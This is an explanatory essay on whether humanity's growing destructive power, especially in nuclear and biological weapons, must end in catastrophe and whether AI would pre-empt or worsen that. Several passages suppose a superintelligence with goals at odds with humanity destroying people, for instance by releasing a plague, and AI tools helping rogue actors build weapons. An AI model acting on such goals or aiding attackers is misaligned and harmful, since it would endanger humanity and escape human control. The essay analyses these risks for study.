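# Whether growing destructive power leads to catastrophe, and whether AI would come first

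## What the question asks and the terms it needs

According to an old argument, humanity's power to destroy grows faster than its wisdom, so weapons of mass destruction will eventually cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. During the Cold War the argument was mostly about nuclear arsenals, which peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Today it is more about biological weapons, because advances in biology could give small groups or even individuals comparable power. A newer dispute concerns artificial intelligence. Some people think AI will arrive before such weapons cause a catastrophe, and will itself destroy humanity or protect it. Others think AI makes the weapons easier to obtain and so brings the catastrophe closer.

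### Four questions in one

Will the power to kill on a vast scale keep growing and spreading? Either can happen without the other. A state that replaces its bombs with larger ones has more destructive power, but the number of people who hold such power stays the same. A cheaper laboratory method can give thousands more people a power that already existed.

The next question is whether somebody will then use the power or lose control of it. Accidents count as well as malice. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

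That leaves how bad the result would be, and whether AI would arrive first.

The first three questions concern successive steps, so their probabilities multiply. To use invented numbers, one person might put the chance that the power spreads widely this century at nine in ten, the chance that somebody then uses it in a large attack at one in two, and the chance that such an attack devastates civilisation at one in ten, which gives 4.5 per cent overall. A second person who accepts the first two figures but puts the last at one in a hundred gets 0.45 per cent. These two people could agree about nearly everything to do with the spread of the technology and the motives of terrorists, and still differ tenfold on the conclusion. AI complicates every step, since it could make one of them more likely or interrupt the sequence before the last.

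### Weapons of mass destruction

The standard definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission listed "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons". The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), quotes the commission as adding any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Read literally, that addition might one day cover an AI system. Comparing the danger from AI with the danger from weapons requires keeping the two separate, so it makes sense to limit the term to nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

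Nuclear, chemical, radiological and biological weapons differ in how much harm they can do and in who can get them. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and a large arsenal can destroy many, but each bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no other kind of group has ever had one. Chemical weapons are much easier to make, as the encyclopedia entry *Weapons of Mass Destruction* notes, but a poison harms only the people it reaches, so killing more people takes more poison and better means of spreading it. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are limited in much the same way. Some biological agents do not pass between people and act much like a poison. A contagious agent copies itself in its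 victims, so the harm can be out of proportion to the amount released, and making one takes skill, equipment and a starting organism rather than a rare metal.

Bostrom illustrates the difference with two imaginary cases. In both, five semi-skilled people work for a year. In the first case, they produce a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become a much worse problem, but most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable in his sense. In the second case, they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. He expects civilisation would then fall within a few years, because only one group needs to succeed. The thought experiment does not establish whether any real pathogen could do this, which is a question for biology.

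### The ladder of severity

It helps to separate four rungs:

- **Thousands dead.** An event that kills or injures at least thousands is a *mass-casualty event*.
- **Millions dead.** This would be a disaster of historic size, though even ten million deaths are little more than a tenth of one per cent of humanity.
- **Civilisational devastation.** Bostrom's threshold is the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent means some 1.2 billion deaths.
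- **Extinction.** Every human being dies.

Devastation would kill more than a thousand times as many people as a disaster with a million deaths, but most of humanity could still be alive afterward. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would be terrible enough to justify drastic measures such as much heavier surveillance. He thought that people who dislike such measures might accept them to prevent a catastrophe far short of extinction.

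The term *existential catastrophe* overlaps with the top rung. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) applied it to any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It covers extinction and ruin from which humanity never recovers, but not a disaster that kills a billion people and is followed by recovery.

People easily mistake a claim about one level of severity for a claim about another, as discussions of nuclear war show. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 per century, a figure that Stephen McAleese uses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). The figure counts only wars that would permanently end humanity's prospects, so a reader who takes it for the chance of any nuclear war will wrongly conclude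 that nuclear war is very unlikely. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential catastrophe, though it could annihilate the cities it struck. He left open whether even an all-out war between the United States and Russia would kill everyone. People make the opposite mistake when they show that a nuclear war is fairly likely over a long enough period and then speak as if they had shown that extinction is likely too.

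No weapon has yet taken humanity to either of the top two rungs. Estimates for those rungs have to rely on models, extrapolation from smaller events and judgement, so they deserve less confidence than estimates for the lower rungs.

### Hazard rates

The *hazard rate* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Small hazard rates add up to large risks, though not by simple addition. If the rate is *h* every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, the chance of getting through *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in those *t* years is

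1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

An annual risk of catastrophe of 0.1 per cent gives about 9.5 per cent over a century, and an annual risk of 0.7 per cent gives about 50 per cent. The second figure is lower than 70 per cent (100 times 0.7) because the later years' risk applies only if the world has avoided catastrophe in the earlier years.

| Hazard rate | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
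|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.7% a year | 6.8% | 30% | 50% | 97% |

At the 0.7 per cent rate, ten or even thirty years without a catastrophe would be normal, so a long peace is weaker evidence of safety than it feels.

If the hazard rate never changes, the chance of a catastrophe approaches certainty over time. But real hazard rates do change. If the rate starts at 0.7 per cent a year and halves every twenty years as defences and treaties improve, the total risk stays below 20 per cent however long one waits. A persistent danger therefore makes catastrophe inevitable only if it doesn't shrink too quickly, and a good part of the disagreement about weapons is about how quickly it shrinks.

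Each level of severity has its own hazard rate. An estimate of 0.7 per cent a year would be modest for an attack that kills thousands but extraordinarily high for human extinction.

### State risk and step risk

A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Large nuclear arsenals are an example, because every year they exist brings another chance that someone will use them. A *step risk*, or transition risk, is concentrated in the change from one condition to another, and the usual example is the creation of the first superintelligent AI. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

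A state risk is a hazard rate that continues year after year. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) describes a transition risk, also called a step risk, as "an impulse of hazard". On a graph of the chance of survival against time, a constant state risk makes the curve fall gradually, while a step risk makes it drop at one point.

A state risk and a step risk can have the same probability over a century but respond differently to timing. Ord put the chance that AI with goals at odds with humanity's causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in ten, almost the same as the total from a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year over a hundred years. Cutting the exposure to fifty years lowers the state risk to 4.9 per cent, but a step risk does not fall just because the step comes sooner, since it depends on how well prepared people are when they take it. There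 is therefore always some reason to leave a condition that carries a state risk quickly, while it may be better to wait before taking a risky step.

Bostrom (2026) illustrates both with a medical comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A patient with severe heart disease has a small risk of dying each day, and the risk accumulates. Surgery could cure the patient but carries a much larger risk of death during the operation. Bostrom likens life without superintelligence to the untreated disease and the launch of superintelligence to the operation. He concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch. The drop in Sandberg's curve would then become a steep stretch, but he thinks the structure of the problem would stay the same.

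McAleese classes synthetic biology as a step risk, a dangerous technology that humanity has to get past. That seems right only if a safer period follows. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open when a dangerous capability appears and close when a protective technology makes the damage tolerable. If protection against engineered pathogens follows soon after the ability to make them, the danger looks like a step risk. If protection takes many decades or never comes, the world has entered a new dangerous state, and the risk accumulates like that of nuclear arsenals. This classification matters to the dispute about AI because a long-lasting state risk gives people a reason to want powerful AI early, provided that the AI would end the risk.

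### Pre-emptive and additional threats

*Superintelligence* means an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use nearly the same definition. An AI that surpasses every human in only one domain, such as chess or virology, is not a superintelligence.

AI is a *pre-emptive threat* if it arrives before a weapons catastrophe would have happened and settles the outcome first, either by destroying humanity or by protecting it from the weapons. "Threat" is an awkward word for the second case, but the term covers both because in either case weapons no longer decide humanity's fate. Similarly, Bostrom's patient will not die of heart disease if the surgery either kills or cures them.

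McAleese argues that the total risk would probably stop growing once superintelligence exists, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent all later ones. An AI that shares human aims might be able to counter new bioweapons and help avert wars, as Bostrom also expects, but somebody has to put it to that use. Rival states might also each have one and keep their arsenals. Superintelligence would then have come first without removing the danger from other weapons, so it would not count as pre-emptive.

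AI is an *additional threat* if it adds risk while leaving the danger from weapons in place or increasing it. AI needs much less capability to be a threat in this sense. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if AI systems skilled in hacking and virology become widespread, they will lower the barriers for rogue actors who want to cause a catastrophe. Such a system need not be superintelligent or have aims of its own. The question of when AI will arrive therefore has two answers, an earlier one for systems that can make weapons more dangerous and a later one for systems that could determine whether growing destructive power leads to catastrophe.

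The same weapon can fall under either label, depending on the role AI plays. If a superintelligence pursuing its own ends released a plague before any human had done so, AI would have pre-empted the weapons catastrophe, even though it killed with a biological weapon. If a terrorist released the same plague with help from an AI system, AI would have been an additional threat. An AI that only speeds up vaccine development fits neither label, since it lowers the hazard rate without changing the rest of the problem.

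The same technology can be additional in the meantime and pre-emptive in the long run. Suppose the hazard rate for civilisational devastation by weapons is 0.1 per cent a year, and AI tools triple it for twenty years, after which a superintelligence arrives and ends the danger from weapons. The risk from weapons over those twenty years is 5.8 per cent instead of 2. Over the whole century it is still 5.8 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent in a world without AI. If the superintelligence's arrival also carries a 10 per cent step risk, the chance of devastation from either cause is about 15 per cent. That is worse than a century without AI but much better than five centuries without it, if nothing else lowers the hazard rate in that time. These figures are also invented, but two people could accept all of them and still disagree about whether AI makes humanity safer, because they could be judging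 over different periods, such as the next twenty years or the next five hundred.

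## The view that power growing faster than wisdom ends in catastrophe

In November 1945, less than four months after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that he could picture St Paul's Cathedral and the British Museum as heaps of rubble. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, reprints the passage. "It is not enough to make war rare", Russell said; the world had to abolish great wars. If armies fought great wars with atomic bombs, reducing the rate of such wars to one every two hundred years would only delay the destruction of civilisation.

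The same entry describes the speech as an early expression of the view that technology will destroy civilisation unless people take extraordinary precautions. Later writers applied the view to other weapons, and most of them complained that humanity's wisdom lags behind its power. They meant different things by wisdom, so they recommended different remedies.

### What each writer means by wisdom

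Ord (2020) recalls in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* that Russell and Albert Einstein led thinking about human extinction for about twenty years and proposed a global government. Under such a government, people could remain as selfish and short-sighted as before, so long as no state kept the means to fight a great war.

The astronomer Carl Sagan extended the worry from one weapon to technology in general. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures discover science, quickly gain the power to alter their world, and enter a "time of perils". Some set limits on what they may do and survive, and others perish. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, quotes Sagan's complaint that humans "have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Sagan was asking mainly for foresight, and he did not think that every civilisation perishes. In 1978 he had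 discussed the idea that the galaxy seems empty because all advanced civilisations destroy themselves, and called such despair "quite premature".

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried more about individuals than about states. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Their products might copy themselves, and making them would take knowledge but not the rare materials or enormous plants that a nuclear weapons programme needs. Joy therefore expected small groups, and eventually single people, to gain destructive power that only states had held. He thought wisdom meant being willing to give things up, and he wanted humanity to relinquish the most dangerous lines of research.

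In *Our Final Century* (2003), another astronomer, Martin Rees, gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. He worried about mistakes as much as terrorism, since well-meaning scientists can also release a pathogen. He found effective oversight lacking, and considered slowing some kinds of science and watching people more closely, but doubted that anyone could enforce a ban in every country.

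The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu blame human motives. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that harming people is generally easier than benefiting them. Anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians this afternoon, but hardly anyone will get the chance to save as many lives. A living body depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to kill. Saving a life requires that somebody is in danger, that the rescuer is able to help, and that nobody else would have done so anyway. As technology increases what one person can do, a few malicious people can therefore undo the work of many decent ones. They think human altruism evolved in small groups and extends only weakly to strangers and future generations, so they want research into improving moral motivation, including by biomedical means.

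The asymmetry seems to hold for single acts. But much of what keeps people alive is standing systems, such as sewers, vaccination programmes and locked doors, that each block many harms at once. The argument shows that an attacker starts with an advantage, but whether that advantage lasts depends on how much everyone else invests in defence.

Ord combines several of these meanings. In *The Precipice* he writes that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover, and elsewhere he adds prudence and patience. He compares a species that lasts a million years to a person who lives to eighty. On that scale, humanity is about sixteen, and a politician who plans for the next election is thinking a few hours ahead. Ord also quotes Barack Obama, who warned at Hiroshima in 2016 that technological progress without equal progress in human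 institutions "can doom us", and called for a moral revolution as well.

People can have wisdom in one of these senses and lack it in another. A kind-hearted biologist who publishes a dangerous result has good motives but poor foresight. Two governments may foresee where an arms race will end and still be unable to stop it, because neither trusts the other to stop first. Every government could sign a ban on a weapon without being able to catch one man building it in his garage. Making people kinder would do little to solve the last two problems, and a world government might do nothing to solve the first.

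### The argument in premises

Without the metaphors, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Destructive capability grows, and humanity does not unlearn it.
2. The capability spreads to more states, groups or individuals.
3. Some of those who have it will use it, or set it off by mistake.
4. Restraint, in whichever sense, grows more slowly than the capability.
5. So, in time, there is a catastrophe.

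The nuclear version of the argument hardly needs the premise that weapons spread. Two superpowers with large arsenals are enough for a catastrophe if they keep the arsenals for long enough and sometimes come close to using them. The biological version depends heavily on weapons spreading. When thousands of people hold a weapon, it is very plausible that at least one of them will use it, but the claim that at least one of nine governments will do so needs a separate argument.

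The claim about restraint is the hardest to check, because nobody has a way to measure wisdom, let alone compare it with explosive yield. Ord writes that humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". Yet in the same book he describes large improvements in moral thinking, including recognition of the rights of women, foreigners and minorities, and a marked shift away from accepting violence as part of society. The two statements are compatible only if general moral progress does little to control weapons. That may be true, but then the premise should be about the kinds of restraint that stop people from using weapons, and each kind has to be examined separately.

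Even if restraint grows more slowly than power, the danger need not increase. If a hundred people a year attempt an attack and the police stop 90 per cent of them, ten succeed. If the number of people later doubles to two hundred and the police stop 99 per cent, two succeed. Power has doubled and restraint has grown by only a tenth, yet the number of successful attacks has fallen by four fifths. With different figures the danger would have risen, so the argument needs a premise about the hazard rate.

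### Whether "in time" follows

Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the hazard rate does not fall fast enough. Suppose that it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every fifty years. If *h* is the starting rate and *T* the time it takes to halve, the hazards of all future years add up to about *hT* / ln 2, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is

e^(−*hT* / ln 2).

With *h* = 0.01 and *T* = 50 the sum is 0.72 and the chance is about 49 per cent. The speed of the decline makes a great difference:

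| Time for a 1% hazard to halve | Chance that the catastrophe never happens |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 75% |
| 50 years | 49% |
| 100 years | 24% |
| 200 years | 6% |
| It never falls | 0% |

A falling hazard is not enough by itself. Humanity has some chance of escaping for good only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total, as they do when the hazard keeps halving at regular intervals. If the hazard instead starts at 1 per cent and falls to a half of that after fifty years, a third after a hundred, a quarter after a hundred and fifty, and so on, the total grows without limit. Catastrophe is then certain in the end, even though the hazard never stops falling.

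The two cases are almost indistinguishable over the first century, with about a 58 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in both. After a thousand years the chance is 49 per cent in the first case and 22 per cent in the second, and after ten thousand it is still 49 per cent in the first but 7 per cent in the second. Eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons therefore cannot show whether catastrophe is inevitable. Any claim either way relies on a view about what institutions and defences will be like centuries from now.

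A 49 per cent chance of permanent escape still leaves a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe, with nearly three fifths of that risk in the first fifty years. So even if the argument does not prove that catastrophe is inevitable, it can still describe a very dangerous period.

Ord argues that the present level of risk, which he thinks is higher than last century's, cannot last for many centuries. Either humanity lowers it to a sustainable level and keeps it there, or it eventually suffers a catastrophe. He denies that extinction is the inevitable, or even the most likely, result of scientific progress. He expects humanity to succeed in lowering the risk, because people cause the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them.

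### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom asks, without using the word wisdom, what technology and the world order would have to be like for a catastrophe to follow almost automatically. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because people have not been especially careful.

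He illustrates what a black ball might be like by rewriting the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs later turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but he imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement had been enough. Szilard sees that he must keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Perhaps Szilard convinces President Roosevelt, who closes every university physics department. The physicists now have free time and good reason to suspect that their field contains something terrible, so some of them work it out. Scientists in other countries discover it independently.

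In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments respond to the burning of the first cities by trying to confiscate glass and batteries, executing people who possess them and paying informants. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can make a bomb. The knowledge survives, or researchers rediscover it, and the danger returns as soon as people can make sheet glass and generators again. Nobody in 1933 could have known that physics would not allow bombs to be made this easily.

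The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if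 doing so badly harmed them.

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring civilisation down. No single person in the story could do this, because carrying bombs to hundreds of cities is hard, but hundreds of people who have never met could each destroy one city. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. The physician John Sotos has built a model of how long civilisation could expect to last once such people had the means to destroy it.

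The incentive to cause destruction can also grow while destruction stays difficult. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to find all of the other's missile submarines, so a first strike would have invited retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever struck first would survive almost unharmed and the other side would perish, so two governments that both wanted peace might race to attack out of fear. He calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could have the same structure if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

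In a Type-2b vulnerability, a very large number of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and together they can cause a catastrophe without any powerful actor. Bostrom's example is a planet that warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. He guesses that half of the world's population might take part for a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income.

The remaining category, Type-0, covers inventions with a hidden flaw, which even sensible and well-coordinated people would pursue because they had miscalculated the risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. But physicists of the same generation badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test, and Bostrom remarks that it was lucky they made their mistake there and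 not in the calculation about the atmosphere.

### Whether there is a black ball

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) also describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training, had believed this for most of his life without stating it, but he now has doubts, partly because intuition can be so unreliable. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. It does sound absurd that bringing together two lumps of metal,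 each small enough for a person to carry, could destroy a city if done fast enough.

Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain under a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and take its oxygen. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that would sweep across the planet. Until then, the idea would seem silly. Nielsen adds that such a disaster could be possible even if it has never happened by chance, because chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while somebody who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones.

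These examples show that failing to imagine a black ball is weak evidence that none exists. They don't show that one is likely, and Leahy's mistake has to be weighed against feared mechanisms, like Teller's burning atmosphere, that came to nothing. Nielsen also points out that whether a black ball exists depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a given molecule can start a pandemic, for example, depends on which antibodies people's immune systems can already make, so people have some control over the answer.

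### Four ways to respond

Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true, because the hypothesis only describes what happens if nothing else changes. Bostrom considers four responses and thinks two of them are unpromising.

One option is to stop inventing things. A general halt would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He finds more selective restraint, of the kind Joy wanted, more sensible. For instance, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. He also favours *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or at least soon after. This gives people more time to prepare, but it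 doesn't solve the problem if destructive technologies still have the advantage once both kinds are mature.

The other is to change what people want, as Persson and Savulescu propose. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be. It might let an average person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation therefore also ranges over several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the old number was enough and the new one is not. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the range covers four powers of ten, the risk falls by 7 or 8 per cent. Better motives would help much more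 against a Type-2a vulnerability, where the decisions of a few governments matter. If two nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, they would have little to fear from a first-strike weapon.

That leaves policing and governance. To stop people whom no punishment deters, a state would have to detect and intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring all of humanity at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

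Such a system would have to cover every country, since the plague could start in any state left unguarded. Bostrom compares a state that refused because its constitution protected privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Global governance would also be the remedy for arms races, where the states themselves are the danger. The hypothesis does not require the arrangement to be fair or democratic. One superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

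Bostrom discusses building the surveillance system before a black ball appears and leaving most of it switched off, because the warning could be very short. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions, while the system would take years to build.

He lists the drawbacks but does not weigh them. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and majorities could use it to crush unpopular ways of life. People who knew that everything was recorded might become bland and cautious. If a world government fell to a bad ideology, there would be no rival state to show a better way. Better policing at home would not necessarily make war less likely either, because the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens.

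### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He noted that many people in the technology world were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. The writer Kevin Kelly had gone further in 2012, claiming that a person working alone can kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. Hanson also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the killing power of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons had about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that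 small actors can do.

Kelly's claim looks too strong. In 2015 one Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people by flying an airliner into a mountain. No Roman could have done that, but a Roman could have set fire to a crowded building, and the difference between those two acts is far smaller than the difference between a cannon and a hydrogen bomb. The historical record seems to favor Hanson's view.

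Bostrom can answer that his hypothesis concerns balls still in the urn. No data series from before 1945 would have predicted the atomic bomb, and Ord notes that the one dropped on Hiroshima did as much damage as thousands of ordinary bombs. That reply is fair, but if black balls arrive without a trend, nobody can cite a trend as evidence that one is coming. The older argument does rely on a trend, the spread of destructive capability to more actors, and the evidence for it has to come from particular technologies, above all in biology.

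The same difficulty affects the best-known slogan on the subject, "Moore's Law of Mad Science". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quipped that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, which Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* describes as a tongue-in-cheek tribute to Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. The slogan is a stronger claim than Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only that one dangerous invention lies somewhere ahead, because it implies that the IQ needed is already falling at a steady rate.

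*open problems in the law of mad science*, a short post on the EA Forum, lists what the slogan leaves vague: why the size and timing of the drops should be constant, what drives them (the post's guess is mostly economic growth), and when in history they began. The post also raises the possibility that, if growth does drive the drops, lifting people out of poverty makes the world more dangerous.

The slogan also gives no starting threshold, which greatly affects how many people could destroy the world. If the threshold were an IQ of 145 today, about 11 million people would be above it. It would fall to 130 in about 22 years, and about 180 million people would then be above it. Nobody has destroyed the world, so either the threshold is far higher than 145 or intelligence is not what holds people back. Money, materials, laboratory skill and help from other people probably matter more.

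Hanson's other objections concern method. He complained that Bostrom looked harder for new advantages of strong government than for new disadvantages. He also cited the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, arguing that it may be very hard to weigh an extreme, unlikely story that favours more government against an equally extreme one that favours less. He doubted that existing institutions handle such stories well, because the policy world had responded badly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology.

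In his defence, Bostrom claims only to have found one reason among many, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A reader commenting on another EA Forum post, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, stresses that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only given a particular kind of black ball, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious use. This answers the charge that he recommends a police state, but it does not fully answer Hanson, because someone who reads thousands of words on what strong government could prevent and a paragraph or two on the harm it could do will probably come away with a lopsided impression.

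### Surveillance as a catastrophe of its own

The greatest danger of a global surveillance state is that it could last. A post on the economics site Econlib (2005) explains why totalitarian regimes have so far been short-lived. To keep up with freer rivals, they have to expose their future leaders to the outside world, and those leaders lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals and no outside world to expose its leaders to. The post therefore names movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps a dictatorship manage its succession as the main technical one.

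Ord describes how such a regime might entrench itself step by step. It would only have to survive for about twenty years, long enough to put surveillance in every room. With AI to watch the recordings, it might then last another hundred years, and could develop still better tools of control in that time. He does not know whether this is possible, but he counts it as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose nearly all of its possible futures, even though everyone was still alive.

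Hanson has long worried that a world government might decay, drift into collective suicide or forbid people to settle other planets. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he added the worry that it might govern well but pursue the wrong goals. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that if a world government destroyed itself at the rate individual people kill themselves, about 13 in 100,000 a year, it would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 26 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. The rate is arbitrary, since governments are not people, but the calculation illustrates how a government that ends one hazard can introduce another. Another reader replied that several states can already destroy a great deal, so a single government might at least reduce the number of governments able to do so.

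Bostrom has two replies. First, a surveillance system that well-meaning people build slowly in calm times, with safeguards, could even lower the risk of tyranny, because it might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would throw together after the first attack. The design might, for instance, require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could see a recording. Second, if the system did raise the risk somewhat, that might be worth accepting. A speaker in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, adds that people who fear government tend to overlook how bad its absence can be, and compares Somalia unfavourably with Stalin's Soviet Union.

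The comparison with Somalia addresses how people live under a regime, but not the objection that the regime might never end. That objection depends on how severe each danger is. Suppose, with invented figures, that total surveillance cut the chance of civilisational devastation this century from 10 per cent to 2, but brought a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible this century would probably accept. Someone who shares Ord's concern for the long-term future might refuse, because humanity could recover from most disasters that kill 15 per cent of the population, but by definition could not recover from a permanent tyranny.

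Nielsen hopes to avoid the choice and sketches what he calls provably beneficial surveillance, which would keep most of the benefits of a liberal society. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines, and some laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. He warns that each measure would protect against only some dangerous technologies, and perhaps only for a while.

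## A model of what happens when many people can cause a catastrophe

How urgently the world needs such measures depends on how long civilisation could last once many people had the means to end it. *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, warns that technology may let a small group destroy the species, and that "if they can, sooner or later they will". John Sotos tried to estimate how long that would take with a model he posted in 2017, revised in 2018 and published as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019).

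### The formula

The model has two inputs. *E* is the number of actors able to end civilisation, and *P* is each actor's chance of doing so in a given year. Sotos counts civilisation as ended if humans go extinct or lose so much technology that, for instance, they can no longer send messages to other stars. This is a stricter criterion than Bostrom's devastation, since a world that had lost 15 per cent of its people might well still be able to send such messages.

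If the actors decide independently, the chance that all of them leave civilisation standing for a year is (1 − *P*)^*E*, and the chance that it survives *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives the median lifetime:

*y* = ln 0.5 / (*E* ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.7 / (*E* × *P*).

The approximation works because ln(1 − *P*) is very close to −*P* when *P* is small. Sotos calls the result the LD50, after the toxicologists' term for the dose that kills half the animals in a test, but his D stands for duration.

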